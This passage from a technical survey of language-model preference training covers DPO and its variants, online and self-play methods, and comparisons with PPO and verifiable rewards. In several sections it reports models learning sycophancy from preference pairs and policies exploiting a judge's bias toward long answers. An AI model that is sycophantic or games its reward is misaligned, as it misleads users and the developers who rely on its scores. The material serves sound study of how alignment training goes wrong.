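This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log(p_C/p_R) as the reward, so DPO favours whatever C does more often than R, in proportion to the ratio of their probabilities. Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6% of challenges and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%, a ratio of more than 20. The student gave in far more often than either, much as the model in the headings experiment went far beyond three.

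Across 15 pairings, the logarithm of this ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The chosen model's own rate can poorly predict the student's. OLMo-2-7B gave in 46.4% of the time, but when it was the chosen model and OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) was the rejected one, the student gave in only 17.9% of the time. The ratio doesn't explain every result either, since pairing two small Llama models with nearly equal rates still raised the student's rate to 21.9%. The formula also doesn't explain how a tendency spreads from ordinary prompts to arguments about facts.

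Training on the same data with KTO, ORPO and SimPO produced rates of 34% to 44%. SFT on the chosen responses alone reached 21.3%, which is consistent with most of the effect coming from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

### What reading the pairs can miss

The 260,000 pairs contained little that a reader would object to, and they appeared to teach the model to resist false claims. Only 4% were conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs, and the model didn't drop a correct answer in any of them. A judge model labeled 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's view. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

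Automated searches did no better. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses, measured inside the model, matched the change that DPO had caused. Removing the top 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although removing 30,000 with the same method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour in earlier work. Under Olmo 3's training settings, the 25,000 pairs that a second method picked as most likely to encourage giving in had no more effect than 25,000 random pairs. The rate of giving in rose with the number of delta-learning pairs, from 14.3% with 10,000 to 33.0% with 100,000. Pairs throughout the dataset each seem to contribute a little to the effect.

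An audit therefore has to cover the text, the models that wrote the responses, and the policy before and after training. Running the challenge test on Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B would have given a warning before training began. But such tests only detect behaviours that somebody thought to measure.

Blank and colleagues recommend pairing models with similar rates of sycophancy, or in practice letting a judge choose from a large pool. Both options have drawbacks. When Qwen3-14B replaced Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected model, the student's sycophancy rate was only 15.8%, but the quality gap that delta learning relies on is also smaller. In the Olmo 3 team's comparison, judged pairs alone scored three points lower than the mixture.

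## Training on fresh samples and on pairwise judgements

The preference pairs described so far exist before training begins, and many contain no text from the model being trained. As the policy changes, its responses move further from those in the dataset. Online training instead samples new responses from the current policy during training and has a judge compare them. Some online methods also drop DPO's assumption that every response has a single hidden score.

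### What a fixed dataset has to cover

Coverage describes how well a dataset represents the responses that a policy might write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it for the case where the reference model wrote the dataset's responses. The data cover a policy π if, for some constant C,

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every prompt x and response y

Global coverage requires one C that works for every candidate policy, so C may have to be very large. If one candidate always writes the same response, and the reference model gives that response a log-probability of −40, C must be at least e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

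Song and colleagues proved that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while RLHF needs only local coverage. Suppose the reference model writes responses A and B half the time each and never writes C. People like A and B equally, and both have a true reward of zero, so the best policy is the reference model. Another policy writes A and B 30% of the time each and C 40% of the time. At β = 0.1, its implicit rewards for A and B are both about −0.05, very close to the true rewards. Its DPO loss is the same as the best policy's, even though it often writes C and the data contain no information about C.

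RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so giving C any probability would make the penalty infinite. Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty is finite, and a large enough error in the reward model's score for C could outweigh it. Song and colleagues therefore assume that the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, since developers commonly clip or normalise them. The trained policy's KL divergence is then at most 2R/β. DPO has no such limit because its implicit reward is unbounded.

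The limit can be loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it is 20, while Huang and colleagues' example policy, which always wrote a one-in-a-million response, reached only 13.8. RLHF's guarantee is also weak in such cases, because the C for local coverage becomes very large.

The proofs show that DPO can end at a bad policy, but they don't show that it usually does. A network shares features between responses, which can help it extrapolate. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the features of response B lie halfway between those of A and C. If the data show only that B beats A, DPO makes C more likely, and C can be the right choice even though it never appears in the data.

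Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO to limit drift directly, and computed it on fresh samples from the policy. Their method, HyPO, needs no labels for these samples. It raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries. PPO's published win rate in a similar setup was still higher, which suggests that scoring the fresh samples also helps.

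### Online and offline training from the same comparisons

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training using the same loss, IPO. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human raters and labelled the response pairs in four public datasets. Offline training applied IPO to those pairs. Online training first fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same pairs, then applied IPO to new pairs generated by the policy and labelled by the smaller model.

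Online training thus had no extra labels from the large model. Even so, it generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. Both approaches over-optimised eventually. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online responses are more varied | train offline on all the online pairs, in random order | little improvement, except on chat data |
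| The offline responses are poor | train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | only slightly better than the SFT model |
| The preference model ranks pairs better than an offline policy does | compare policies' ranking accuracy with their win rates | the preference model ranked better, but a policy's accuracy did not predict its win rate |
| Contrasting two responses works badly offline | train on the chosen response alone | the gap remained on two of three datasets |
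| The policies are too small | use policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | the gap narrowed slowly |

The most informative test shuffles the pairs saved from the online run. Training on them in their original order reproduces that run, because the loss and the starting model are the same. Random order leaves the coverage unchanged, but the pairs no longer match the policy being trained on them. A little shuffling did no harm, so the pairs only need to come from a policy close to the current one.

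Coverage still explains part of the gap in some settings. When Tang and colleagues trained on chosen responses alone, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. On two of three datasets, the difference between them also shrank with larger policies.

In the test of response quality, the finished online policy was strong, but a model trained offline on its pairs was, surprisingly, much weaker. In a last experiment, pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better than pairs taken entirely from later stages of online training. The remaining explanation was on-policy sampling, since a policy learns most from comparisons between responses that it is currently likely to write.

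This isn't a general rule, since Olmo 3 improved when trained on pairs that two Qwen models had written. Tang and colleagues also used older T5 models and simulated labels, so the gap they measured may be a different size in current models.

### Online DPO step by step

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, made DPO online with a simple loop:

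1. Take a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
2. Ask a judge model which response is better, averaging its scores over both orders.
3. Treat the winner as chosen and the loser as rejected, and take one DPO step.
4. Repeat with the updated policy.

The gradient passes only through the DPO loss, so the update treats the sampled responses and the judge's verdict as fixed. The same loop works with IPO and SLiC. Human annotators could in principle replace the judge, but Guo and colleagues saw changes in behaviour only after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 comparisons at 128 pairs per step.

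The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of three PaLM 2 models in the study, and the judge was the largest. On Reddit summaries, human raters preferred online DPO 64% of the time and offline DPO 8% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Online DPO also won clearly on helpfulness and harmlessness. Offline DPO's win rate began to fall sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

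This comparison changes two things at once, because offline DPO learned from human labels and online DPO from a much larger model's labels. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with smaller judges, fresh samples did not make up for a weak judge. According to Gemini Pro, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time with the large judge, 47% with a medium one and only 36% with a judge the size of the policy. Human raters scored offline DPO and online DPO with the smallest judge almost the same, at 3.46 and 3.41 out of 5.

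In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma et al. (2024) found that almost all the benefit of reinforcement learning from a judge model's feedback came from using a stronger model to judge answers than to write the SFT data. Plain SFT on GPT-4's answers did better than the existing pipelines.

A strong judge only partly explains Guo and colleagues' results, however. They also used the large judge's labels to train a reward model and ran ordinary reinforcement learning against it. When raters chose between four methods, they picked online DPO 58% of the time and this reinforcement learning method 3%. Online DPO's summaries were much longer, but they also scored higher than the other methods' summaries of the same length.

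Changing the judge's instructions directly controlled answer length. On the helpfulness task, asking the judge to favour short or very short answers reduced the average length from about 120 tokens to 90 or 40, respectively. Quality fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, compared with 3.19 for the SFT model.

Iterative DPO updates the data less often. In each round, the policy answers thousands of prompts, a judge or reward model picks a better and a worse response to each, and developers train the policy on these pairs with standard DPO. The resulting model then generates the next batch of responses. This lets developers keep generation and training separate, but the data become slightly out of date within each round.

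### Models that judge themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the policy as its own judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer out of five. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair for DPO.

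| | After SFT | After one DPO round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became a slightly better judge without any new judging examples. The scoring examples had a much larger effect, since a model fine-tuned on the answers alone agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. The win rates probably overstate the improvement, because the responses more than doubled in length and the rates are not adjusted for it. Gains on mathematics and reasoning were small. Yuan and colleagues ran only these rounds and did not test for reward hacking.

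Self-judging fails when the policy and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers a question incorrectly 60% of the time and, as judge, always scores the incorrect answer higher. About 48% of its pairs will contain one correct and one incorrect answer, and training on any of these pairs will reinforce the incorrect one. Unlike random labelling errors, these errors all favour the incorrect answer, so collecting more samples doesn't help.

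*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version of the loop, in which the reward is the model's own log-probability, log π_t(y|x). If the current policy also serves as the reference model, the formula for the best policy gives

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1, an answer that starts with 60% probability against a single alternative rises to 69%, 83% and 96% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct. This sharpening helps on questions where the model's most likely answer is right. The paper cites reasoning experiments in which log-probability rewards did better than trained reward models.

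An outside signal can correct errors that the loop would reinforce. In one experiment in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 both writes plans for alignment experiments and grades them, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 gives the grader written feedback. This is meant to require far fewer judgements from Opus than having it score every response.

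### Preferences that no score can express

A better judge cannot help if the training method assumes a score that doesn't exist. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three responses and three groups of people. In a version with specific numbers, 35% of the population prefer A to B, 35% prefer B to C, and 30% prefer C to A. Each group decides the other comparisons by tossing a coin.

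A then beats B 67.5% of the time, B beats C 67.5% of the time, and C beats A 65% of the time. If people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.03 for A, 0 for B and −0.03 for C, which predict nearly even splits. A policy that maximised this reward without a KL penalty would always write A, although 65% of people would choose C over A. If the group that prefers C to A grew to slightly more than a third, the policy would switch to always writing C.

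The KL penalty softens this. If the reference model writes all three equally often, the best policy at β = 0.1 writes A, B and C with probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%. At β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the probabilities are 82%, 15% and 3%.

Munos and colleagues propose a different goal, based on a game between two policies. Each writes a response, and the one that a randomly chosen person prefers wins. The Nash policy is

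π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that π wins. It is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent, and no opponent can beat it more than half the time. In the example, it writes A 35% of the time, B 30% and C 35%. Small changes in the population change these shares only slightly. IPO also maximises a win rate, but in its offline form the opponent is fixed.

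The method needs a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent circular preferences, and Munos and colleagues expect it to depend less than a reward model on which responses appeared in its training data. They note an old dispute over whether individuals have circular preferences, but the example shows that a population can have them even if no individual does.

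### Finding the Nash policy

The obvious method is self-play, where the policy keeps training to beat its current self. In the example, this can cycle. If the policy mostly writes A, training favours C, then B once C is common, and then A again. The average of the policies from throughout training can still approach the Nash policy, but storing and sampling from dozens of large models is impractical.

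Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference model. They proved that the latest policy itself converges to the Nash policy of a game with a KL penalty, with an error proportional to 1/T after T steps. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every response. In their summarisation experiment, blends that gave the reference model a weight of 12.5% to 37.5% worked best. PaLM 2 preferred the 12.5% version's summaries to an RLHF model's 60% of the time, but Munos and colleagues caution that they did not design the test to show which approach is better.

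Later theoretical work studies settings closer to real networks. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses policies with adjustable parameters and a form of self-play equivalent to online IPO, which is similar to the online training in Tang and colleagues' experiments. It proves that the latest policy converges with high probability, but its analysis also suggests that stability may be limited. To address this, the paper proposes Nash Prox, which runs self-play inside a more stable outer procedure, and also tests it on language models.

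### Self-play preference optimisation

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) turns self-play into a simple loss. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from a classic rule for solving two-player games:

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π_t|x))

Here P(y ≻ π_t|x) is the response's average win rate against the current policy, and η sets the step size. This is the formula for RLHF's best policy with the win rate as the reward, 1/η in place of β and the current policy as the reference model. SPPO approximates the logarithm of the normalising constant by η/2. The loss for each response is

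L = [ log(π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) − η(P(y ≻ π_t|x) − 1/2) ]²

With η = 2, a response that wins 80% of its comparisons has a target log-ratio of 0.6, so training pushes it toward being about 1.8 times as likely. A response that wins 20% has a target of −0.6, and one that wins half has a target of 0, meaning its probability should not change. Because each response has its own target, SPPO discourages both responses' probabilities from falling together, which DPO and IPO allow.

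In each of three rounds, Wu and colleagues sampled five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, compared all five with one another to estimate their win rates. Training used only the best and worst response to each prompt.

Wu and colleagues proved that the average of the policies approaches the Nash policy, with an error proportional to 1/√T after T rounds. The theorem assumes that each round solves its objective exactly and that η shrinks as the number of rounds grows. It motivates the method but doesn't explain the experimental results, because the experiments used three rounds, the last policy instead of the average, and η = 1,000. At that value, a win rate of 60% gives a target log-ratio of 100, which a response can't reach if its initial log-probability is above −100.

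Those results were good. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 17.1% before training and wrote answers averaging 1,676 characters:

| Loss | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| Iterative IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |

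With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%. On GSM8K, three rounds of DPO lowered Mistral's accuracy from 41.9% to 32.3%, while it was 42.7% after SPPO. The advantage over DPO partly depends on the implementation. Snorkel, a public model trained from the same Mistral model with three rounds of DPO, reached a win rate of 26.4%. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, SPPO scored barely higher than the original model (7.59 against 7.51 out of 10).

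### Exploiting a pairwise judge

A policy can exploit the mistakes of a learned pairwise judge, just as it can exploit a reward model's. This appears to have happened in Wu and colleagues' IPO runs. After the third round, PairRM preferred IPO's answers to SPPO's, but IPO scored more than eight points lower than SPPO on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 was the judge. IPO's answers were much longer, and Wu and colleagues believe IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards length. They had chosen every method's settings using PairRM's judgements on held-out prompts, which can favour settings that exploit the judge.

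They argue that SPPO itself did not over-optimise, because using PairRM to pick the best of 16 SPPO answers still raised the win rate from 28.5% to 32.1%. But the same procedure raised Snorkel's win rate from 26.4% to 30.0%, and Snorkel's answers were about as long as IPO's. PairRM can evidently pick out better answers from a model that has learned to write long ones, so this test is weak evidence against over-optimisation.

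A judge can also be too confident. Two responses that mean the same thing should each win about half the time, but a judge may give one of them a near-certain win. SPPO then makes that response more likely and the other less likely, even though neither is better. *S-SPPO* (2026) identifies this as a cause of policies degenerating during self-play. Its method reduces the judge's confidence when two responses are similar in meaning and keeps the model's internal representations of responses distinct. The resulting model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

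## Preference losses compared with reward-model training

Training a reward model adds no information about what people prefer to the comparisons it is trained on, and neither does sampling new text from the policy. In principle, then, DPO should lose nothing by skipping the reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that RLHF and DPO share the same optimal policies, however many comparisons there are and whatever responses they cover. The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum, that the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, and that the network can represent the resulting policy.

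Most experiments have nevertheless favoured RLHF. The theoretical explanations begin with what happens when those assumptions fail.

### When a network is too small

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes what DPO does when its network cannot represent the best policy and so cannot fit the true reward. DPO picks, among the rewards the network can express, the one whose predicted choices best match the recorded ones. Pairs that people compared more often count for more, so the result depends on which pairs are common in the data.

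Their example has three responses and a policy with a single adjustable number, θ. The policy gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising A always lowers B. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A 73% of the time, and at β = 2 DPO matches this by setting θ to 0.5:

| Response | True reward | Reference model | DPO | RLHF with an accurate reward model |
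|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 33% | 51% | 23% |
| B | 2 | 33% | 19% | 45% |
| C | 0 | 33% | 31% | 32% |
| Average true reward | | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.13 |

DPO has made the best response less likely and left the policy worse than before training. More data would not help, nor would better coverage, since the reference model already generates each response a third of the time. RLHF avoids this mistake because it averages the reward over everything the policy generates, so the loss on B counts against the gain on A. If most of the comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have improved the policy too.

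Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number to each response's implicit reward. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent, and a penalty limits how much they absorb of the part that should change the policy. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 difficult questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

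The reward model can be the weak part instead. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out all four combinations, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | both methods reach it | DPO reaches it; RLHF may not |
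| Policy network cannot | RLHF finds the best policy available; DPO may not | either method can win |

DPO works better than reward-model training when the policy is strong but the reward model is too weak to represent the preference comparisons accurately. InstructGPT's largest policy, for example, had 175 billion parameters, while its reward model had only 6 billion.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large on safety data, treating an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained only the last part of the reward model, online DPO beat RLHF. They also attribute DPO's advantage over PPO in the original DPO experiments to a weak reward model. That cannot fully explain the result, since on film reviews DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward.

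For DPO and reward-model training to be equivalent, Yang and colleagues also require the best policy to prefer the chosen response in each pair. They found that 45.5% of pairs violated this condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. DPO's derivation does not use the condition, so the figure is poor evidence of a gap between the two methods.

Both approaches depend heavily on the reference model. In the same data, the reference model's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of 47, while the reward differences shifted the best policy's gaps by only 0.2 on average. To test the effect of a bad reference model, Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. DPO then reached a length-adjusted win rate of only 15% to 17% on AlpacaEval 2, while a variant that adds a margin to the DPO loss reached 24% to 28%.

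### Learning a simple reward from limited data

DPO may need more comparisons than training a reward model does, even when both networks are large enough. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy generates one token at a time, so its choice of first token has to reflect how good the likely continuations are.

Suppose people care only whether a response cites a source, so the reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. A reward model then has to learn a single feature. Suppose also that the reference model goes on to cite a source 90% of the time after one opening and 10% of the time after another. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of the first opening relative to the second by a factor of 2.2. DPO has to learn such a shift for every possible opening, even though the rule behind all of them is simple.

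Shi and colleagues turned this into a theorem about responses of two tokens, with a reward that depends on only k out of d features. With n comparisons, the squared error of a reward model can be as low as roughly

k log d / n

while DPO's is at least roughly

d / n

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log d is 69, so DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons as reward-model training, ignoring constants. Real rewards may depend on a larger share of features. The paper cites an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features matter. At 5%, DPO needs about 3 times as many comparisons.

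Reaching the smaller error requires searching every possible set of k features, which is impractical when d is large. For an efficient method, the proven error is √(k log d / n), which shrinks more slowly as n grows. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is around d² or more, and with that much data the efficient method's guarantee is no better than d/n. The theorem therefore proves a gap only for an ideal reward learner, not for the reward models that developers train.

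The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

### When checking is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how hard the two learning problems are. In many tasks, checking an answer is much easier than producing one. In the earlier route puzzle, for example, a DPO model ranked routes almost perfectly but never produced a valid one.

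When recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, a simple reward model can explain the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward. DPO searches directly among many policies that fit the comparisons equally well, including ones that are not the best for any simple reward. This could give RLHF an advantage even if the reward model and the policy have the same architecture. If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear in tasks where writing a good answer is as easy as recognising one.

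To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both online and offline training, so the optimiser could not explain any difference. They report evidence against three rival explanations: that online training stays closer to the reference model, that fresh samples make the optimisation easier, and that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data. The second resembles the on-policy explanation that Tang and colleagues were left with. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against their own hypothesis, and they do not rule out that the others contribute.

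### Head-to-head results

Two comparisons from 2024 established the view that PPO beats DPO when implemented well. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found PPO ahead in every test, from dialogue to competitive programming. They attributed PPO's poor results in academic benchmarks to its implementation and identified the three changes that mattered most: using large batches, rescaling each batch's advantages (how much better each response did than expected), and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. On the hardest programming benchmark, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% of problems, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system. According to Shi and colleagues, some of these comparisons gave PPO a perfect reward signal, which a reward model fitted to human choices would not provide.

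*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared DPO and PPO on the same preference data, using at most 60,908 examples from each dataset. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. With StackExchange data, PPO improved on the SFT model but DPO did not.

PPO does not lead DPO in every comparison. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and scored them out of 10 on MT-Bench. PPO beat DPO on SmolLM3 (4.94 against 4.70), lost on Llama 3.2 (6.23 against 6.45) and nearly tied on Qwen3 (7.37 against 7.39). Neither method changed any model's score by more than 0.15 points, so this test could hardly have distinguished the two methods.

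### Twenty variants and four model sizes

Comparisons between methods are hard to trust when each paper uses its own models, data and code. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) put 51 algorithms into one framework and completed about 240 training runs for roughly $700 in total. All the runs used instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, while SFT used the dataset's correct solutions.

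The main comparison covered eight algorithms at up to four sizes. These are the GSM8K scores for the seven main rows:

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B (add-on matrices only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not run | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
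| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO (online reinforcement learning) | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run | not run |

As model size increases from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the ranking of the offline methods almost reverses, with SFT falling from first to last and SimPO rising from last to first. But these scores count an answer only if it is in the required format, and formatting explains much of the change. When Li also scored the answers accepting any format, DPO led at 7 billion parameters with 85.0%, and SimPO fell to fourth of the five with 81.0%. SFT was still last, so formatting alone does not explain its fall.

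Formatting also explains the strange results at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model scored 62.9% under lenient marking.

The 7-billion-parameter runs trained only small add-on matrices, while the runs on smaller models in the table trained all the weights. Li attributes the reversal to model size because the two methods gave similar scores at 3 billion parameters. That check is weak because scores at that size mostly reflect formatting, and there was no full training run at 7 billion.

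A separate test compared plain DPO with 19 other preference losses at 1.5 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each. None was significantly better. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, and 11 of the others averaged higher, with ORPO the highest at 53.9% (p = 0.013). Because 19 comparisons are likely to produce some low p-values by chance, Li required p below 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO by that standard, and it was worse, averaging 38.2%.

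This result is limited evidence that the losses are equivalent. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, so a variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about six points to count as significant. The test therefore rules out large improvements over DPO but not gains of two or three points, the size that many papers on new losses report.

SimPO's result also depends on its settings. Li did not tune each loss, and ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, although Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5. To meet the target margin γ, the chosen response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected one's by 5 at β = 0.1, but by only 0.25 at β = 2.

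The choice of method made almost no difference outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 on the harder MATH benchmark. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one.

GRPO, which the next section explains, beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but took 2.8 processor-hours compared with 0.33 for DPO. The study included no online runs above that size, and PPO was not among its eight algorithms. It therefore provides much more evidence about how preference losses compare with one another than about how they compare with training with a learned reward model. It also covers only one model family and one kind of preference data, and Li notes that human preferences could produce a different ranking.

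### Best-of-n and the highest possible reward

Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues also tested, uses a reward model to pick the best of n responses, so it improves answers without training the policy. Choosing among n responses cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the original model, so the KL divergence from that model is at most log n, or 9.2 for n = 10,000.

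At Apple, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compared best-of-n, PPO, GRPO and DPO with the highest reward that any method could reach at the same KL divergence. They proved that for the best policy π* at a given β,

gain in average reward = β × [ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*) ]

Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the best policy writes the better one 88% of the time. The two divergences are 0.33 and 0.43, so the formula gives a gain of 0.38, which matches the rise in average reward from 0.50 to 0.88.

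Estimating the limit requires no training. One can sample responses from the reference model, score them and average the scores, weighting each score r by exp(r/β). Repeating this calculation for many values of β traces out the limit. About 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough for a stable estimate.

The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model for Reddit summaries and the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr for safety training. Best-of-n stayed on or close to the limit for every n up to 10,000. PPO, GRPO and DPO were far below it at every KL divergence tested, even though Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried many settings and reported only the best run of each. For PPO and GRPO, the training algorithm therefore fails to capture much of the available reward. Possible reasons include drawing too few samples per prompt and poorly calibrated rewards.

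DPO's shortfall is harder to interpret. DPO trained on human comparisons without using the reward model's scores, so it may have learned to write responses that people like but this reward model scores poorly. The limit applies to the reward model's score, not to true quality, and best-of-n can also exploit a faulty reward model, as in the riddle about the sponge.

Best-of-n also requires a lot of computation. To stay near the limit at the highest KL divergences, it had to generate and score almost 10,000 responses for each prompt, which is too many for any deployed system.

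Developers who use separate reward models can also average several of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging reduces the harm from errors that are independent between the models. It does not remove errors that all the models share, and reward models built from the same base model are likely to share some.

### Stability

Scores vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li's DPO, SFT and GRPO runs each had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points over three seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2 points for IPO and 1.8 for both KTO and SimPO. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, since plain DPO had a standard deviation of 2.3 points in the 20-variant test at the same model size. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

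Many of the seeds had no effect at first because PyTorch's data shuffler was using its own default seed, so supposedly different runs saw the same examples in the same order. Li fixed the fault and repeated the main runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but each score at 7 billion still amounts to a single run. In the 20-variant test, 12 losses each ended training at exactly the same value for all five seeds, yet their accuracies differed for unclear reasons.

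By these figures, GRPO is no more sensitive to the seed than DPO is, but it is far more sensitive to the details of the algorithm. At 1.5 billion parameters, the standard version reached 58.0%, while two versions that compute the update over whole responses instead of individual tokens reached only 39.6% and 5.2% (both measured at an earlier point in training). PPO showed a similar weakness in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where its results depended on batch size and advantage scaling.

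Preference losses also have failures. Two of the 20 variants had standard deviations above 4 points. SPPO's accuracy was 52.6%, higher than plain DPO's, even though its training loss rose to 84, which would normally suggest a ruined model. ORPO had the best average in that test, with a standard deviation of 0.6. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, however, ORPO lowered Llama 3.2's MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen3's from 7.35 to 5.41, while SmolLM3's barely changed.

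## Reinforcement learning from programmatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check whether a response is right, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the Allen Institute's open models, introduced the name. It changed only the reward in the RLHF objective and kept the other parts, including the KL penalty.

### The training loop

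One round of training works like this:

1. Take a prompt that comes with a known answer or a set of tests, and sample several responses from the current policy.
2. Extract the final answer from each response, or run the code it contains.
3. Compare the result with the answer key or with the output that the tests expect.
4. Give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
5. Update the policy so that passing responses become more likely, then repeat with fresh samples.

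A response with the right answer earns the full reward even if its reasoning is wrong, because the program checks only the result.

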